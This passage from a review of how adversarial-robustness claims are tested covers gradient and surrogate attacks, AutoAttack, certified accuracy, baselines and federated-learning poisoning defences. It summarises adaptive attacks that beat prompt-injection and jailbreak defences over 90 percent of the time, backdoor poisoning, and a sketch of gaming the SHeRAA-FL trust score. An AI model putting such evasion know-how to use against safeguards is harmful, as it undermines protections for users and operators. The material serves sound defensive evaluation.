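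Some defences add randomness, such as by randomly cropping each image before classifying it. An attacker can use the gradient for one crop to fool the model on that crop, but the model will use a different one next time. A competent attacker therefore averages the gradient over many crops to find a change that works on most of them. Testers who skip the averaging will underestimate the drop. They also need to score each attacked image on many crops, because an image that fools the model on 30 percent of crops will usually be classified correctly in a single trial, though an attacker who can resubmit it will soon succeed.

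### Gradient attacks on a tree ensemble

Some models have no usable gradient. *Optimized CatBoost machine learning (OCML) for DDoS detection in cloud virtual machines* (Samy, Bahaa-Eldin and colleagues, 2026) uses CatBoost to detect distributed denial-of-service attacks, in which many machines flood a server with traffic. CatBoost adds up the outputs of many decision trees. Each tree checks whether input values exceed certain thresholds, such as whether a connection sends more than 500 packets per second. Raising the rate from 480 to 490 crosses no threshold, so the output stays the same, but raising it to 501 changes the output in one jump. The gradient is therefore zero everywhere except at the thresholds, where it doesn't exist. FGSM applied directly to such a model would multiply ε by the sign of zero, which is zero, and leave the input unchanged.

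Samy and colleagues worked around this by training a neural network as a surrogate for the detector and computing the attacks on the surrogate. The detector's accuracy was 99.2 percent on clean data. At ε = 0.1, it fell to 97 percent under FGSM, 80 percent under Carlini-Wagner and 71 percent under PGD.

The article calls these attacks white-box, but an attacker with full knowledge would have attacked the CatBoost model itself rather than a surrogate. Inputs that fool one model often fool another, so a surrogate attack is a reasonable way to test the detector against an outsider who can't see it. But such an attack may fail because the two models have different decision boundaries. This could explain why Carlini-Wagner did less damage than PGD. Carlini-Wagner looks for the smallest change that fools the surrogate, and that change may be too small to cross the nearest CatBoost threshold. Samy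 and colleagues instead interpret the 80 percent as a sign that the model learned "genuinely robust features" and did not rely on obscured gradients, although a tree ensemble has no gradients to obscure.

Other details of the test are unclear. The article gives the number of PGD steps as 20 in one place and 40 in another. It describes adversarial training as five passes through the data with ten PGD steps per batch, which is how one trains a neural network. But CatBoost adds trees one after another, so the model trained this way may have been the surrogate. The article gives the mean accuracy under attack as 84.4 percent, but the three figures average 82.7. It describes the resulting gap of 16.5 points as "minimal accuracy loss".

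Samy and colleagues rightly ran three attacks, reported the most damaging one and plotted accuracy over a range of ε. If they had run only FGSM, they would have reported a drop of 2.2 points, when the same surrogate could produce one of 28.2. A better test would attack the detector directly, by submitting altered connections and observing how its outputs change. For tree ensembles of moderate size, a solver can compute the smallest change to an input that alters the output, because the trees' thresholds divide the possible inputs into a finite number of regions.

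Surrogate networks are common in this field. *An enhanced ensemble defense framework for boosting adversarial robustness* also describes attacks computed on a surrogate, with two layers of 100 neurons. PGD ran for 100 iterations but Carlini-Wagner for only 9, so if Carlini-Wagner looks weak, the short search is a likely reason.

### Testing a new model with old attacks

An attack can also be out of date. In *A Novel Deep Learning based Model to Defend Network Intrusion Detection System*, Roshan, Zafar and Haque (2023) attacked a neural network with FGSM, PGD, Carlini-Wagner and JSMA, which changes only the few features that most influence the answer. They then retrained the network on attacked inputs and tested it again.

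| Attack | Accuracy before retraining (%) | Accuracy after retraining (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.54 | not given |
| FGSM | 57.95 | 98.70 |
| JSMA | 66.58 | 98.47 |
| PGD | 56.81 | 98.68 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 61.74 | 71.56 |

Singhal and Kumar cite this result in their review of industrial networks, although the data come from CICIDS-2017, a general network traffic dataset. Three of the four attacks appear to have almost no effect on the retrained model. Under FGSM, it scores slightly higher than the original model did without an attack.

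The procedure makes these three scores hard to interpret. The printed algorithm runs the attacks once, on the original network, and uses the resulting inputs both to retrain the network and to test it afterwards. If the code followed the algorithm, nobody attacked the retrained network, and the test measured whether it had learned to classify altered connections it had already seen. A high score on that test is unsurprising, especially since FGSM shifts every feature by the same amount, which may leave a pattern that a network can easily learn.

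The 71.56 percent accuracy under Carlini-Wagner is the most informative figure in the table. It is 27 points below the original clean accuracy, even though the retraining included inputs from this attack. Roshan and colleagues report this openly and leave resistance to Carlini-Wagner for future work. A new attack computed on the retrained network might lower all four scores.

### Attacks designed against the defence

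An adaptive attack has to get past every part of the defence. For example, if a system filters out suspicious inputs and classifies the rest, the attacker needs a change that passes the filter and fools the classifier. An attack designed only to fool the classifier may be blocked by the filter, making the whole system look robust.

*A digital twin and deep-learning ensemble for cyber attack detection* reports tests of a detector for industrial control systems against three standard attacks and one designed to evade it. The detector identified 78.6 percent of attacks under FGSM, 75.2 percent under PGD, 72.8 percent under Carlini-Wagner and 68.3 percent under the designed attack. The designed attack lowered detection by a modest 4.5 points more than Carlini-Wagner, the strongest of the standard attacks. The article deserves credit for including this test, which gave its least favorable result.

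The difference between reported and re-tested results can be far larger. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, released in October 2025 and published at USENIX Security in 2026) re-tested 12 defences meant to stop prompt injections and jailbreaks, in which a user gets a language model to break its rules. For most of them, the originally reported attack success rate was near zero. When attackers adapted to each defence and had ample resources, they succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the 12.

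The original evaluations typically used a fixed set of known attack texts, or a weak automatic search that took no account of the defence. A near-zero success rate on a fixed set is good evidence that the defence stops those particular attacks, but an attacker can change the attack in response to the defence. Nasr and colleagues put in far more effort than a casual user would, so their success rates don't predict how often ordinary misuse succeeds, but they do refute the claim that these defences withstand determined attackers.

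### Checks that expose a failed attack

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) contains a checklist of common flaws in robustness tests. Several of the checks take little compute and test the attack rather than the model.

The attack should bring accuracy to zero when the budget is unlimited. If every feature runs from 0 to 1 and the attacker may change each by 1, the attacker can turn any input into any other, including one that the model assigns to a different class. If the model still gets 40 percent right, the attack is broken. Accuracy also has a limit at a budget of ε = 0.5, because the attacker can then set every feature of every input to 0.5. This makes all inputs identical, so the model's prediction is the same for all of them and its worst-case accuracy can't exceed the share of the most common class. A higher score at that budget shows that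 the attack missed changes it was allowed to make.

Adding steps to an attack should never raise the model's accuracy. If it does, the step size is probably wrong, or the code keeps the last change it tried even when an earlier one was better. If accuracy is still falling at the largest number of steps tested, the attack ended too early.

An attack with many steps should do at least as much damage as FGSM within the same limits. *Adversarial Attacks on Intrusion Detection Systems in In-Vehicle Networks* reports a case where it did not. With the same cap on the change to each feature, FGSM made the first layer of a car's intrusion detector misclassify 518,045 additional samples, while PGD added none. The basic iterative method, which is essentially PGD without a random starting point, added 511,941. Because the two iterative methods are so similar, PGD's result almost certainly reflects a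 faulty setting or a bug. A paper that had run only PGD could have reported no drop in accuracy for a detector that is vulnerable to FGSM.

Attackers who know more should do more damage. Someone with full access to the model can also use any black-box method, so a black-box attack that beats the gradient attacks is a sign of masked gradients. The simplest black-box method is random guessing. The 2020 survey describes a version suggested by Carlini and colleagues, which samples random points far from the input and, whenever one fools the model, searches only at smaller distances. If random guessing finds errors within the budget and PGD doesn't, the PGD result is not evidence of robustness.

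Passing these checks doesn't prove that an attack is strong, because the search can still miss the most damaging change to an input. Carlini and colleagues call the items on their checklist neither necessary nor sufficient for a complete evaluation, and warn against following them without considering the particular defence. The best protection is to let other people attack the model, which is much easier if the model and code are public. In an earlier re-examination of published defences that they cite, rebuilding the defences took five times as long as attacking them.

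### Scoring each input by its worst attack

Researchers who run several attacks usually report a separate accuracy for each. To measure the effect of an attacker who picks the best attack for each input, a tester counts an input as correct only if the model gets it right under every attack:

$$\text{combined accuracy} = \frac{\text{number of inputs that survive every attack}}{\text{number of test inputs}}$$

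If two attacks each break 30 of 1,000 inputs, each causes a drop of 3 points. The combined drop is also 3 points if they break the same 30 inputs, but 6 if they have none in common. The average drop is 3 points either way. Assuming that no attack corrects a mistake, the combined drop is between the largest single drop and the sum of all the drops. For Khalil and colleagues' detector, FGSM at 0.3, PGD and Carlini-Wagner together could therefore have caused a drop of 5.95 to 13.51 points. Only the saved answers for each connection could narrow this range.

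The most damaging attack also differs from one detector to the next.

| Detector | No attack (%) | FGSM (%) | PGD (%) | Carlini-Wagner (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khalil and colleagues' detector, ε = 0.3 for FGSM and PGD | 98.73 | 95.67 | 94.23 | 92.78 |
| CatBoost detector | 99.2 | 97 | 71 | 80 |
| Neural network retrained on attacked inputs | 98.54 before retraining | 98.70 | 98.68 | 71.56 |

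With FGSM alone, all three papers could have reported a drop of about three points or less. PGD reveals the CatBoost detector's weakness, but revealing the retrained network's weakness requires Carlini-Wagner.

AutoAttack, introduced by Croce and Hein (2020) in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, makes the combined score routine to compute. It runs four attacks one after another, and an input counts as robust only if all four fail. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one searches for the smallest successful change, and one uses random search without gradients. Users don't choose any settings, which removes one way to run a weak attack, whether by accident or on purpose. Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to more than 50 published models. According to Durgule's summary, many that had appeared reliable did significantly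 worse. Those models are now old, but AutoAttack still determines the ranking on RobustBench, a widely used leaderboard for robust image models.

AutoAttack comes closer to the worst case for some types of change than for others. Scionis and colleagues compared it with the best result from a large pool of attacks on 13 image models. They scored each attack from 0 to 100 percent by how near it came to that best result over the whole range of budgets, so a score of 100 percent would mean only that no attack in the pool did better. AutoAttack scored above 98 percent on all 13 models when the budget capped the change to each pixel. When the budget capped the overall length of the change instead, its score fell to 93.7 percent on one model, and a combination of attacks they chose reached 98.4. AutoAttack doesn't cover attacks that alter a few pixels by any amount.

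Two programs that supposedly run the same attack can differ far more than this. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) summarises AttackBench, which tested 102 attacks on nine image networks and allowed each attack the same number of passes through the model. AttackBench uses the same kind of score, and one of AutoAttack's PGD variants scored 90.9 percent on small colour images when run from one software library but 26 percent from another, called ART. Cinà and colleagues attribute such gaps to details such as the loss function and the number of restarts from new random points. Roshan and colleagues also used ART to attack their intrusion detector, but they ran other methods on other data, so these results don't show that their attacks were faulty. The results are still a good reason to name the library and, when the drop is surprisingly small, to repeat the attack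 with a second one.

### Accuracy at several budgets

Even a perfect attack finds the worst case only for the perturbation budget tested. In *AI-Driven Problem Solving for Cyber-Physical Systems Security*, Kulothungan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained a linear classifier on small images of handwritten digits, as a stand-in for a camera system that reads gauges or road signs. They attacked it with FGSM at five perturbation budgets (ε). Accuracy fell from 94.9 percent on clean images by 2.7 points at ε = 0.02, or 12 of the roughly 450 test images. Beyond ε = 0.1, more than a quarter of the originally correct answers became wrong.

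If Kulothungan and colleagues had tested only the smallest budget, their undefended model would have looked robust, as in Hummel and colleagues' test. They describe their results as an unmitigated baseline and recognise that a digit classifier is only a proxy for a real perception system. FGSM is a weak attack, but that matters less here than usual because a linear classifier's scores change linearly with the input, so a single step can do most of the possible damage.

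A plot of accuracy against ε, from ε = 0 until accuracy reaches zero, shows whether accuracy levels off after a small drop or soon falls sharply. The ranking of models can also change with ε. One model may lose little accuracy at first and then collapse, while another declines steadily from the start but is more accurate at larger ε. Scionis and colleagues found that nearly every defence they tested changed rank when ε moved away from its standard value. Of 20 models for small colour images, 17 moved by at least five places when ε limited the overall length of the change to the image.

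One proposal is to rank models by the area under the whole curve, measured against the best results from any model in the comparison. This avoids choosing a single ε arbitrarily, but it gives weight to budgets that may not matter to a particular user. Someone who knows that attackers can change a sensor reading by at most 5 percent should look at the part of the curve up to that point.

### Certified accuracy

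Attacks can only lower the upper bound on worst-case accuracy. A lower bound requires a proof. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model gets right and for which a mathematical argument rules out any successful change within the budget. The three figures always fall in the same order:

$$\text{certified accuracy} \le \text{worst-case accuracy} \le \text{accuracy under attack}$$

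Suppose a model has 95 percent clean accuracy, 92 percent accuracy under attack and 70 percent certified accuracy at the same budget. The largest possible drop is then between 3 and 25 points, so these figures can't settle a claim that no attack within the budget can lower accuracy by more than 5 points. If certified accuracy were 91 percent, the largest drop would be at most 4 points, and the claim would hold for every attack within the budget, including those not yet invented.

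The proof is easy for a linear classifier such as the one for digits. Each class has a score, which is a weighted sum of the pixels. If no pixel can change by more than ε, the lead of the right class $y$ over another class $k$ can shrink by at most

$$\varepsilon \sum_i |w_{y,i} - w_{k,i}|,$$

where $w_{y,i}$ is the weight of pixel $i$ in the score for class $y$. If the lead over every other class is larger than this, no attack within the budget can change the answer.

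Neural networks are harder to certify because they have many layers. One approach computes the range of values each neuron could take when the input varies within the budget, and passes these ranges from layer to layer. It treats all the extremes as if they could occur together, which is usually impossible, so the ranges grow too wide and the method fails to certify many inputs that are safe. Exact methods avoid this but become too slow for large networks.

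Randomised smoothing works for larger models. It adds random noise to many copies of an input, classifies each copy and takes the majority answer. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and at least a share $p$ of noisy copies get the winning answer, with $p$ above one half, then no change of length less than

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the majority, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.25$, a 90 percent majority guarantees the answer up to a length of 0.32, and a 99 percent majority up to 0.58. More noise extends the guarantee but makes the images harder to classify, so clean accuracy suffers. Each input may need thousands of classifications to estimate $p$. The guarantee therefore holds with a stated level of confidence and not with certainty, and certified accuracy itself varies with the training seed.

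A certificate also covers only the changes included in its definition, and an intruder may make others, such as lengthening a connection. The problem is more basic for language models, because nobody has precisely defined every way to reword a harmful request. Most papers on robustness therefore rely on attacks alone, as the 2020 survey observed of its own field. This is reasonable when certification is impractical, as long as the paper presents its result as an upper bound.

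### Are worst-case attackers realistic?

Many practitioners object that real attackers are much weaker than the ones in these tests. An intruder seldom has the detector's gradients, can't change every feature, and must keep the malicious traffic working after changing it. Roshan and colleagues note that network traffic features may depend on one another, take only certain values, or be impossible for an attacker to alter. So a detector that fails under unrestricted PGD could still stop every real intruder.

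The objection justifies a narrower threat model. The digital-twin tests, for instance, kept altered readings within each sensor's range and let each change depend only on past and present data. The substitute-network study changed only features that don't affect how the traffic functions. The most realistic tests use physical equipment, such as the water-tank testbed described in *Adversarial Machine Learning in Industrial IoT*, where attacks that evaded the detector caused surges in the water level and shut down a controller.

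However, realistic limits don't guarantee that the model is safe. Roshan and colleagues cite an experiment by Sheatsley and others in which attacks on data with such constraints still caused misclassification more than 95 percent of the time. The tester still has to search just as hard for successful attacks within the narrower threat model.

Limits on what an attacker can do are different from limits on how hard the tester tried. If an intruder can't alter a protocol field, a test can fairly leave that field alone. But nothing makes an intruder stop after one step of FGSM or ignore the defence. Secrecy falls between these two kinds of limit. An attacker may not know the model today, but a claim that depends on this should include it as a condition, because the claim will fail if the model leaks or the attacker learns enough from its outputs.

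A claim of robustness should cover only the kind of attack that was tested. Samy and colleagues' results support the claim that their detector kept 71 percent accuracy on PGD inputs computed on a separate neural network at ε = 0.1. This is useful to an operator whose likely attackers would work from their own copy of the detector. The results don't show how the detector would perform against someone who can send it trial traffic and watch which connections it blocks.

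## What the drop should be compared with

A defended model that loses two points under a strong attack might have lost two points without the defence. The drop is evidence for the defence only if researchers compare it with a baseline, which is a result obtained under some other condition. Different baselines expose different mistakes, so a claim of robustness usually needs several.

### The same model without the defence

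The essential baseline is a model with the same design, training data and tuning effort but no defence, under the same attack method and budget. Testers should compute the attack afresh for each model. The benefit of the defence is then

$$\text{benefit} = a'_{\text{defended}} - a'_{\text{undefended}},$$

where $a'$ is accuracy under attack.

Hummel and colleagues' undefended digit model lost only 1.05 points of accuracy under PGD at ε = 0.02, so someone who added a useless defence and tested only at that budget could have credited the defence for the small drop. At ε = 0.30 the undefended model's accuracy fell to 0.41 percent, so if a defended version still scored 90 percent, nearly all of that accuracy would be due to the defence.

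Researchers can find out which parts of a defence matter by removing them one at a time, but they have to test each version under attack. Kibriya, Siddiqa and colleagues (2026), in *A hybrid deep learning and residual connection-based architecture for intrusion detection*, built a detector for hostile messages on a car's internal network. They retrained it without some of its layers, then without a connection that carries information past several layers. Accuracy on one type of hostile traffic fell from 99.99 percent to between 99.91 and 99.96 percent. These results support their choice of design for ordinary accuracy, but they don't show which parts would help against an intruder who disguises messages to get past the detector, because the tests included no disguised messages.

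### Random noise of the same size

Kibriya and colleagues also tested the detector on slightly altered messages. They added random noise to the timestamps, shifted each message's identifier by one, and changed the data bytes, which run from 0 to 255, by at most one. The largest change in accuracy across all four types of hostile traffic was 0.00007, or about 26 of 366,577 messages.

They say the alterations imitate sensor and timing noise, which is sensible to test because a car's sensors and clocks are imperfect. But they conclude that the test confirms "the robustness of the IDS [intrusion detection system] to input-level disturbances". That phrase also covers changes chosen by an attacker, which are much more harmful than random changes of the same size.

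A linear classifier with $n$ features and weights $w_i$ shows why. An attacker's changes all push its score in the harmful direction, but if each feature moves up or down by ε at random, most of the effects cancel:

$$\text{attacker's shift} = \varepsilon \sum_i |w_i| \qquad \text{typical random shift} = \varepsilon \sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

When the weights are all the same size, the attacker's shift is larger by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$. That factor is about 3 for the car detector's ten inputs and about 55 for a small colour image with 3,072 values. Surviving random noise at ε = 0.1 on such images is therefore comparable to surviving an attack at about ε = 0.002. The same reasoning roughly applies to neural networks, because they often behave almost linearly for small changes.

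An intruder also has no reason to change a data byte by only one. In *Assessing the Resilience of Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems to Adversarial Manipulation*, Longari, Cerracchio and colleagues (2025) altered sequences of malicious car messages to evade detection while trying to preserve their intended effect. An attacker with full knowledge of the detector lowered its performance by up to 60 percent. An attacker with only the training data lowered it by up to 39 percent, and one with neither the data nor the detector by up to 43 percent. These figures don't predict how Kibriya and colleagues' detector would perform, because the study tested different ones, but they show that detectors of this general kind can fail badly against changes an attacker chooses.

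For the two attackers with limited knowledge, the alterations sometimes made the malicious messages easier to detect. Longari and colleagues could see this because they had the detection rate for the unaltered messages to compare with.

Noise is still worth including in an attack test, because it provides the same kind of check on PGD as random guessing does.

### A model that always gives the same answer

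Most of the messages in Kibriya and colleagues' test data are normal. A program that labelled every message normal would score 88 to 89 percent on the four test sets from one of their random splits, and 77 to 92 percent across all three splits. If their detector's accuracy fell from nearly 100 to 88 percent, a drop of only about 12 points, it might be missing every hostile message.

One way to account for this is to measure how far a model gets from the trivial score to a perfect one. If the trivial predictor has accuracy $t$ and the model has accuracy $a$,

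$$\text{skill} = \frac{a - t}{1 - t}.$$

When $t$ is 88 percent, a drop in accuracy from 99 to 97 percent lowers skill from 0.92 to 0.75. The two points lost are nearly a fifth of the model's original advantage over a program that does nothing.

A simple model or a handwritten rule is a tougher comparison. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, recommend including both. When they retested VulDeePecker, a neural network that finds vulnerabilities in source code, a simple linear classifier did better on the same data. For the car detector, a natural comparison is a rule that flags any message with identifier 0, since the data set's denial-of-service attack floods the car's network with such messages. If that rule loses no more accuracy under attack than the neural network does, the neural network's small drop is not a reason to use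 it.

### The best undefended model on clean data

Many defences lower clean accuracy. If the drop is measured from the defended model's own clean accuracy, this loss disappears from the result. The full cost, measured from the best undefended model, has two parts:

$$\underbrace{a_{\text{best}} - a'_{\text{defended}}}_{\text{full cost}} = \underbrace{(a_{\text{best}} - a_{\text{defended}})}_{\text{given up in advance}} + \underbrace{(a_{\text{defended}} - a'_{\text{defended}})}_{\text{reported drop}}$$

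Suppose the best undefended model scores 98 percent on clean data and 40 percent under attack, while the defended model scores 92 and 91 percent respectively. The paper can report a drop of one point, but the defended model's accuracy under attack is seven points below the undefended model's clean accuracy, and users who switch to the defended model lose six points when there is no attack.

The defence may still be worth having. If a share $\pi$ of inputs is attacked, the undefended model gets $98 - 58\pi$ percent right and the defended one gets $92 - \pi$ percent right. These are equal when $\pi$ is about 10.5 percent. If all errors are equally bad, an operator who expects a smaller share of inputs to be attacked is better off without the defence. Errors are seldom equally bad in security, and where one missed intrusion is as bad as a hundred false alarms, the defence can be worthwhile at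 a much lower share.

### The strongest published defence

An undefended model is a weak baseline when others have already published defences. Researchers should compare a new defence with the best of these under the same attack and budget, and tune both with equal care.

Image researchers can compare their drop with those on RobustBench, where entries face AutoAttack under shared limits. The standard limit for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images, is a change of 8/255 of the brightness range to each pixel. Bartoldson and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, reported a model with about 94 percent clean accuracy and 74 percent under AutoAttack at that limit. Its accuracy under attack was about three points better than the previous best, but the drop was still 20 points. A reported drop of two points at the same limit is therefore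 far more likely to reflect a weak attack than an extraordinary advance. Because new entries change the ranking, a paper should state the date it was consulted.

Authors in other fields often copy their rivals' scores from earlier papers, as Kibriya and colleagues do when they compare their detector with four earlier ones. Their comparison is reasonable for ordinary detection, but it doesn't measure robustness because all the scores are for unaltered traffic. Copied scores can also come from different models or data splits, so a difference between two defences' scores may be due to the test set-ups.

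### Federated learning and SHeRAA-FL

The choice of baseline matters especially in federated learning. There, a server sends a model to several clients, each client trains it on private data and returns the new weights, and the server combines the weights and starts another round. In the plain version, federated averaging, the server takes an average weighted by the amount of data each client has. A client that sends corrupted weights can change this average a lot.

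Several standard defences change how the server combines the weights. The median takes the middle value of each weight, and the trimmed mean discards the highest and lowest values before averaging. Krum picks the client whose weights lie closest to those of its neighbours, and Multi-Krum averages the weights of several such clients. All four assume honest clients outnumber malicious ones.

Ariffin (2025), in *Mitigating adversarial attacks in federated learning based network traffic classification applications*, proposes a more elaborate system, SHeRAA-FL. It checks whether clients have tampered with their training program and gives each a trust score. It then groups clients by organisation, tries several ways of combining their weights, and keeps the one with the highest accuracy on evaluation data. The main test used ISCX-VPN 2016, which contains network traffic in ten classes such as email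 and Netflix. One to four of the six clients flipped the labels on all their training data.

| Method | Accuracy with no attackers (%) | 1 attacker | 2 attackers | 3 attackers | 4 attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging (no defence) | 90.42 | 72.27 | 46.51 | 26.18 | 4.72 |
| Averaging with less weight for known attackers | 90.35 | 79.29 | 77.26 | 78.68 | 82.36 |
| Median | 90.54 | 89.34 | 88.65 | 83.26 | 4.06 |
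| Trimmed mean | 87.01 | 84.55 | 83.77 | 14.86 | 3.36 |
| Krum | 90.79 | 89.71 | 88.66 | 80.06 | 0.36 |
| Multi-Krum | 87.95 | 91.43 | 89.84 | 89.05 | 0.37 |
| SHeRAA-FL | 91.31 | 91.45 | 91.00 | 89.37 | 86.44 |

This comparison is better than those in many papers because it includes the undefended system, which shows that the attack is damaging, and varies the number of attackers. Ariffin also published the source code.

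The abstract contrasts a 5.33 percent reduction in accuracy for SHeRAA-FL with a 99.6 percent reduction for "other approaches". Both figures are relative and come from the test with four attackers. In absolute terms, SHeRAA-FL lost 4.87 percentage points. The 99.6 percent reduction applies to Krum and Multi-Krum. Averaging with less weight for attackers lost only 8.8 percent, but it had an unrealistic advantage because Ariffin assumed that the server already knew who the attackers were.

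With four attackers among six clients, the honest clients are a minority. Krum selects weights that agree with one another, and here those come from the attackers, so it builds the model from malicious weights. Ariffin notes that Krum assumes fewer than 33 percent malicious clients, which among six clients allows only one. With one attacker, Multi-Krum scored 91.43 percent and SHeRAA-FL 91.45 percent, and with three attackers they were only 0.32 points apart. SHeRAA-FL's advantage is that it kept working where its rivals' main assumption fails.

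The system could do so because it had information that the rival methods lacked, including the program checks and labelled evaluation data. A fairer comparison in the four-attacker test would be with a simple method that has the same information, such as discarding every client whose model does badly on the evaluation data and averaging the rest. If that method did equally well, the system's result would be due to the evaluation data and not to its other parts.

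Multi-Krum also shows how a drop can mislead when each method is compared with its own clean accuracy. Its accuracy rose from 87.95 percent without attackers to 89.05 percent with three, a drop of −1.10 points, while SHeRAA-FL lost 1.94 points. Multi-Krum looks more robust by this measure. But its accuracy under attack was 2.26 points below the best clean accuracy in the table, 91.31 percent, while SHeRAA-FL's was 1.94 points below it.

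Ariffin ran two further attacks in which malicious clients corrupted the weights directly, by setting them to zero or reversing the direction of training. Several defences then scored exactly 40.82 percent. Facebook audio makes up 41.0 percent of the data set, so these models were almost certainly labelling everything as Facebook audio. Two other recurring scores, 30.97 and 7.13 percent, closely match the shares of Netflix and email, and a score of 6.16 percent, which appears once, matches that of YouTube. The defences that scored 40.82 percent failed as completely as those that scored 7.13 percent, and scored higher only because their models gave everything the label of a more common class.

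For backdoors, the undefended baseline shows that accuracy is the wrong measure. With four malicious clients, the accuracy of plain federated averaging rose from 90.42 to 90.87 percent, while that of SHeRAA-FL fell from 91.31 to 90.78 percent, so nobody could tell from accuracy that SHeRAA-FL included a defence. The attack success rate was 60 percent for plain averaging and zero for SHeRAA-FL, which is much stronger evidence for SHeRAA-FL than any of the small drops in accuracy.

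SHeRAA-FL did less well when the attackers flipped the labels of a single class. With three attackers, its F1 score on that class, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.864, compared with 0.970 for Multi-Krum. With four attackers, SHeRAA-FL scored 0.955 and Multi-Krum scored 0.322. Adding the fourth attacker reversed the ranking, so two papers that each tested only one of these attacker counts would have reached opposite conclusions.

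None of the attacks Ariffin describes was adaptive. The trust score gives 15 points for an unaltered training program, 5 for data with no suspicious repeated pattern, and up to 10 for a local test model that classifies well, including 5 for an F1 score of at least 60 percent. An attacker who knew these rules could leave the program alone and flip some of the labels before the system records a fingerprint of the data. By flipping only some, the attacker could keep the test model's F1 score above 60 percent and collect most of the points. Whether SHeRAA-FL would withstand this attack is an open question.

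*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2022) had already argued that papers testing such defences assumed many more compromised clients than an attacker could control in a large deployed system. It found that under more realistic conditions, simple defences worked well and needed little computation. A test with four attackers among six clients therefore looks extreme for a network of millions of phones, but less so for six routers owned by a few organisations, where one break-in compromises 17 percent of the clients.

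Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2023) reviewed 50 papers on defences in *On the Pitfalls of Security Evaluation of Robust Federated Learning* and criticised the choice of easy data sets, among other habits. As a case study, they retested FedRecover, a method for repairing a poisoned model. It did well on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the two simple image collections used in the original FedRecover paper, but poorly on two harder ones. Ariffin went beyond simple images by using two sets of network traffic and CIFAR-10, though the published CIFAR-10 comparison covers only backdoors. In that comparison, the clean score for one rival method comes from that method's own paper, which used a larger network.

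### How common these mistakes are

Arp and colleagues looked for ten pitfalls in 30 machine-learning papers from leading security conferences. Two reviewers assessed each paper, and a third helped settle disagreements. Sampling bias, where the data don't represent the real problem, was at least partly present in 90 percent of the papers. Data snooping, where training uses information that wouldn't be available in practice, was at least partly present in 73 percent. Inappropriate threat models, laboratory-only tests, and unsuitable performance measures each affected more than half. The other five pitfalls were inaccurate labels, spurious correlations, settings tuned on the test data, inappropriate baselines, and failure to account for how rare attacks are. These were less common, but each affected at least 17 percent of the papers.

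Every paper had at least three of the ten pitfalls, and the papers discussed only 22 percent of the instances. Arp and colleagues then surveyed the papers' authors. The 49 who replied represented 13 of the papers, and all agreed that their work might suffer from at least one pitfall. The sample of papers is small and comes only from top conferences, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to the whole field.

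One of their experiments shows how a model's accuracy can be inflated before any attack begins. They trained a detector of malicious Android apps on 10,000 harmless apps from Google's store and 1,000 malicious ones from Chinese stores, then repeated this with malicious apps from Google's store. Accuracy fell from 99.4 to 98.0 percent, but the share of malicious apps detected fell from 96.4 to 84.6 percent. Always answering "harmless" would have been 90.9 percent accurate in both cases. The detector had partly learned to tell the stores apart, and one of its strongest signs of a harmless app was the web address of Google's store. Anyone who used 99.4 percent as the clean accuracy would therefore measure the drop under attack from an inflated baseline.

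Several of the same researchers later extended the work to language models in *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025), which examined 72 papers from 2023 and 2024 for nine pitfalls. Every paper had at least one, and the papers discussed only 15.7 percent of those present. Two of the pitfalls can make a comparison between a defended and an undefended model misleading. The first is that a product name such as ChatGPT can refer to several versions. *Chasing Shadows* showed that the version and the number of bits used to store the weights both affect resistance to jailbreaks. If researchers test the undefended model in March and the defended one in June, an update by the provider could produce the whole difference. They should therefore name the exact version and test it with and without the defense. The second is prompt sensitivity, because a prompt tuned for the defended model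 can make the undefended one look worse than it is.

Lack of awareness hasn't been the main obstacle for some time. *Dos and Don'ts* has been public since 2020, and a 2026 guide, *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments*, still lists the pitfalls from that paper and advises researchers to read it before they design an experiment.

| Baseline | Question it answers | False conclusion it prevents |
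|---|---|---|
| Same model without the defence, under the same attack | Did the defence reduce the damage? | A defence works, when the attack would have done little harm anyway |
| Random noise of the same size | Is the attack more harmful than chance? | A model that tolerates noise will withstand an attacker |
| Constant answer | How much of the accuracy requires any skill? | A detector still works at 88 percent, when it may be missing every attack |
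| Simple model or rule | Does the complex model add anything? | A small drop justifies a complicated system |
| Best undefended model on clean data | What does the defence cost in total? | A defence costs one point, when it gave up six beforehand |
| Strongest published defence, with the same budget and information | Is the new defence an improvement? | A defence is the best available, when its rivals faced conditions they were never designed for |

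## How uncertain the measured drop is

If a defended model loses two points of accuracy under attack and an otherwise identical undefended model loses three, the defence may have helped, or the defended model may have had a lucky training run. The same procedure could have produced a range of drops, so authors need to estimate how wide that range is.

| Source of variation | Repeat that makes it visible | New training needed? |
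|---|---|---|
| Choice of test inputs | Calculate from the saved answers, or collect new inputs | No |
| Randomness in the attack | Rerun the whole attack on the same model | No |
| Training seed | Retrain with other seeds | Yes |
| Split into training and test data | Split the data again, retrain and retest | Yes |
| Tuning choices | Repeat the search for good settings, then retrain | Yes, many times |

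Williams (2026), in *A Review of and Best Practices for Comparing Machine Learning Models*, distinguishes comparing finished models from comparing the training methods that produce them. An interval over test inputs describes one finished model, while an interval over seeds describes the training method. Researchers who propose a defence usually make a claim about the method, but many have tested only one model.

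Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, measured how much variance several of these sources cause. On five tasks, including image classification and sentence classification, they trained 200 models per source, varying only that source. Resampling the data caused the most variance. The random starting weights generally caused less than half as much, and in a separate experiment, tuning caused about as much as the starting weights. The models are old and were not tested under attack, so the order could be different for an accuracy drop. Still, researchers who vary only the starting weights may be leaving out the largest source of variance.

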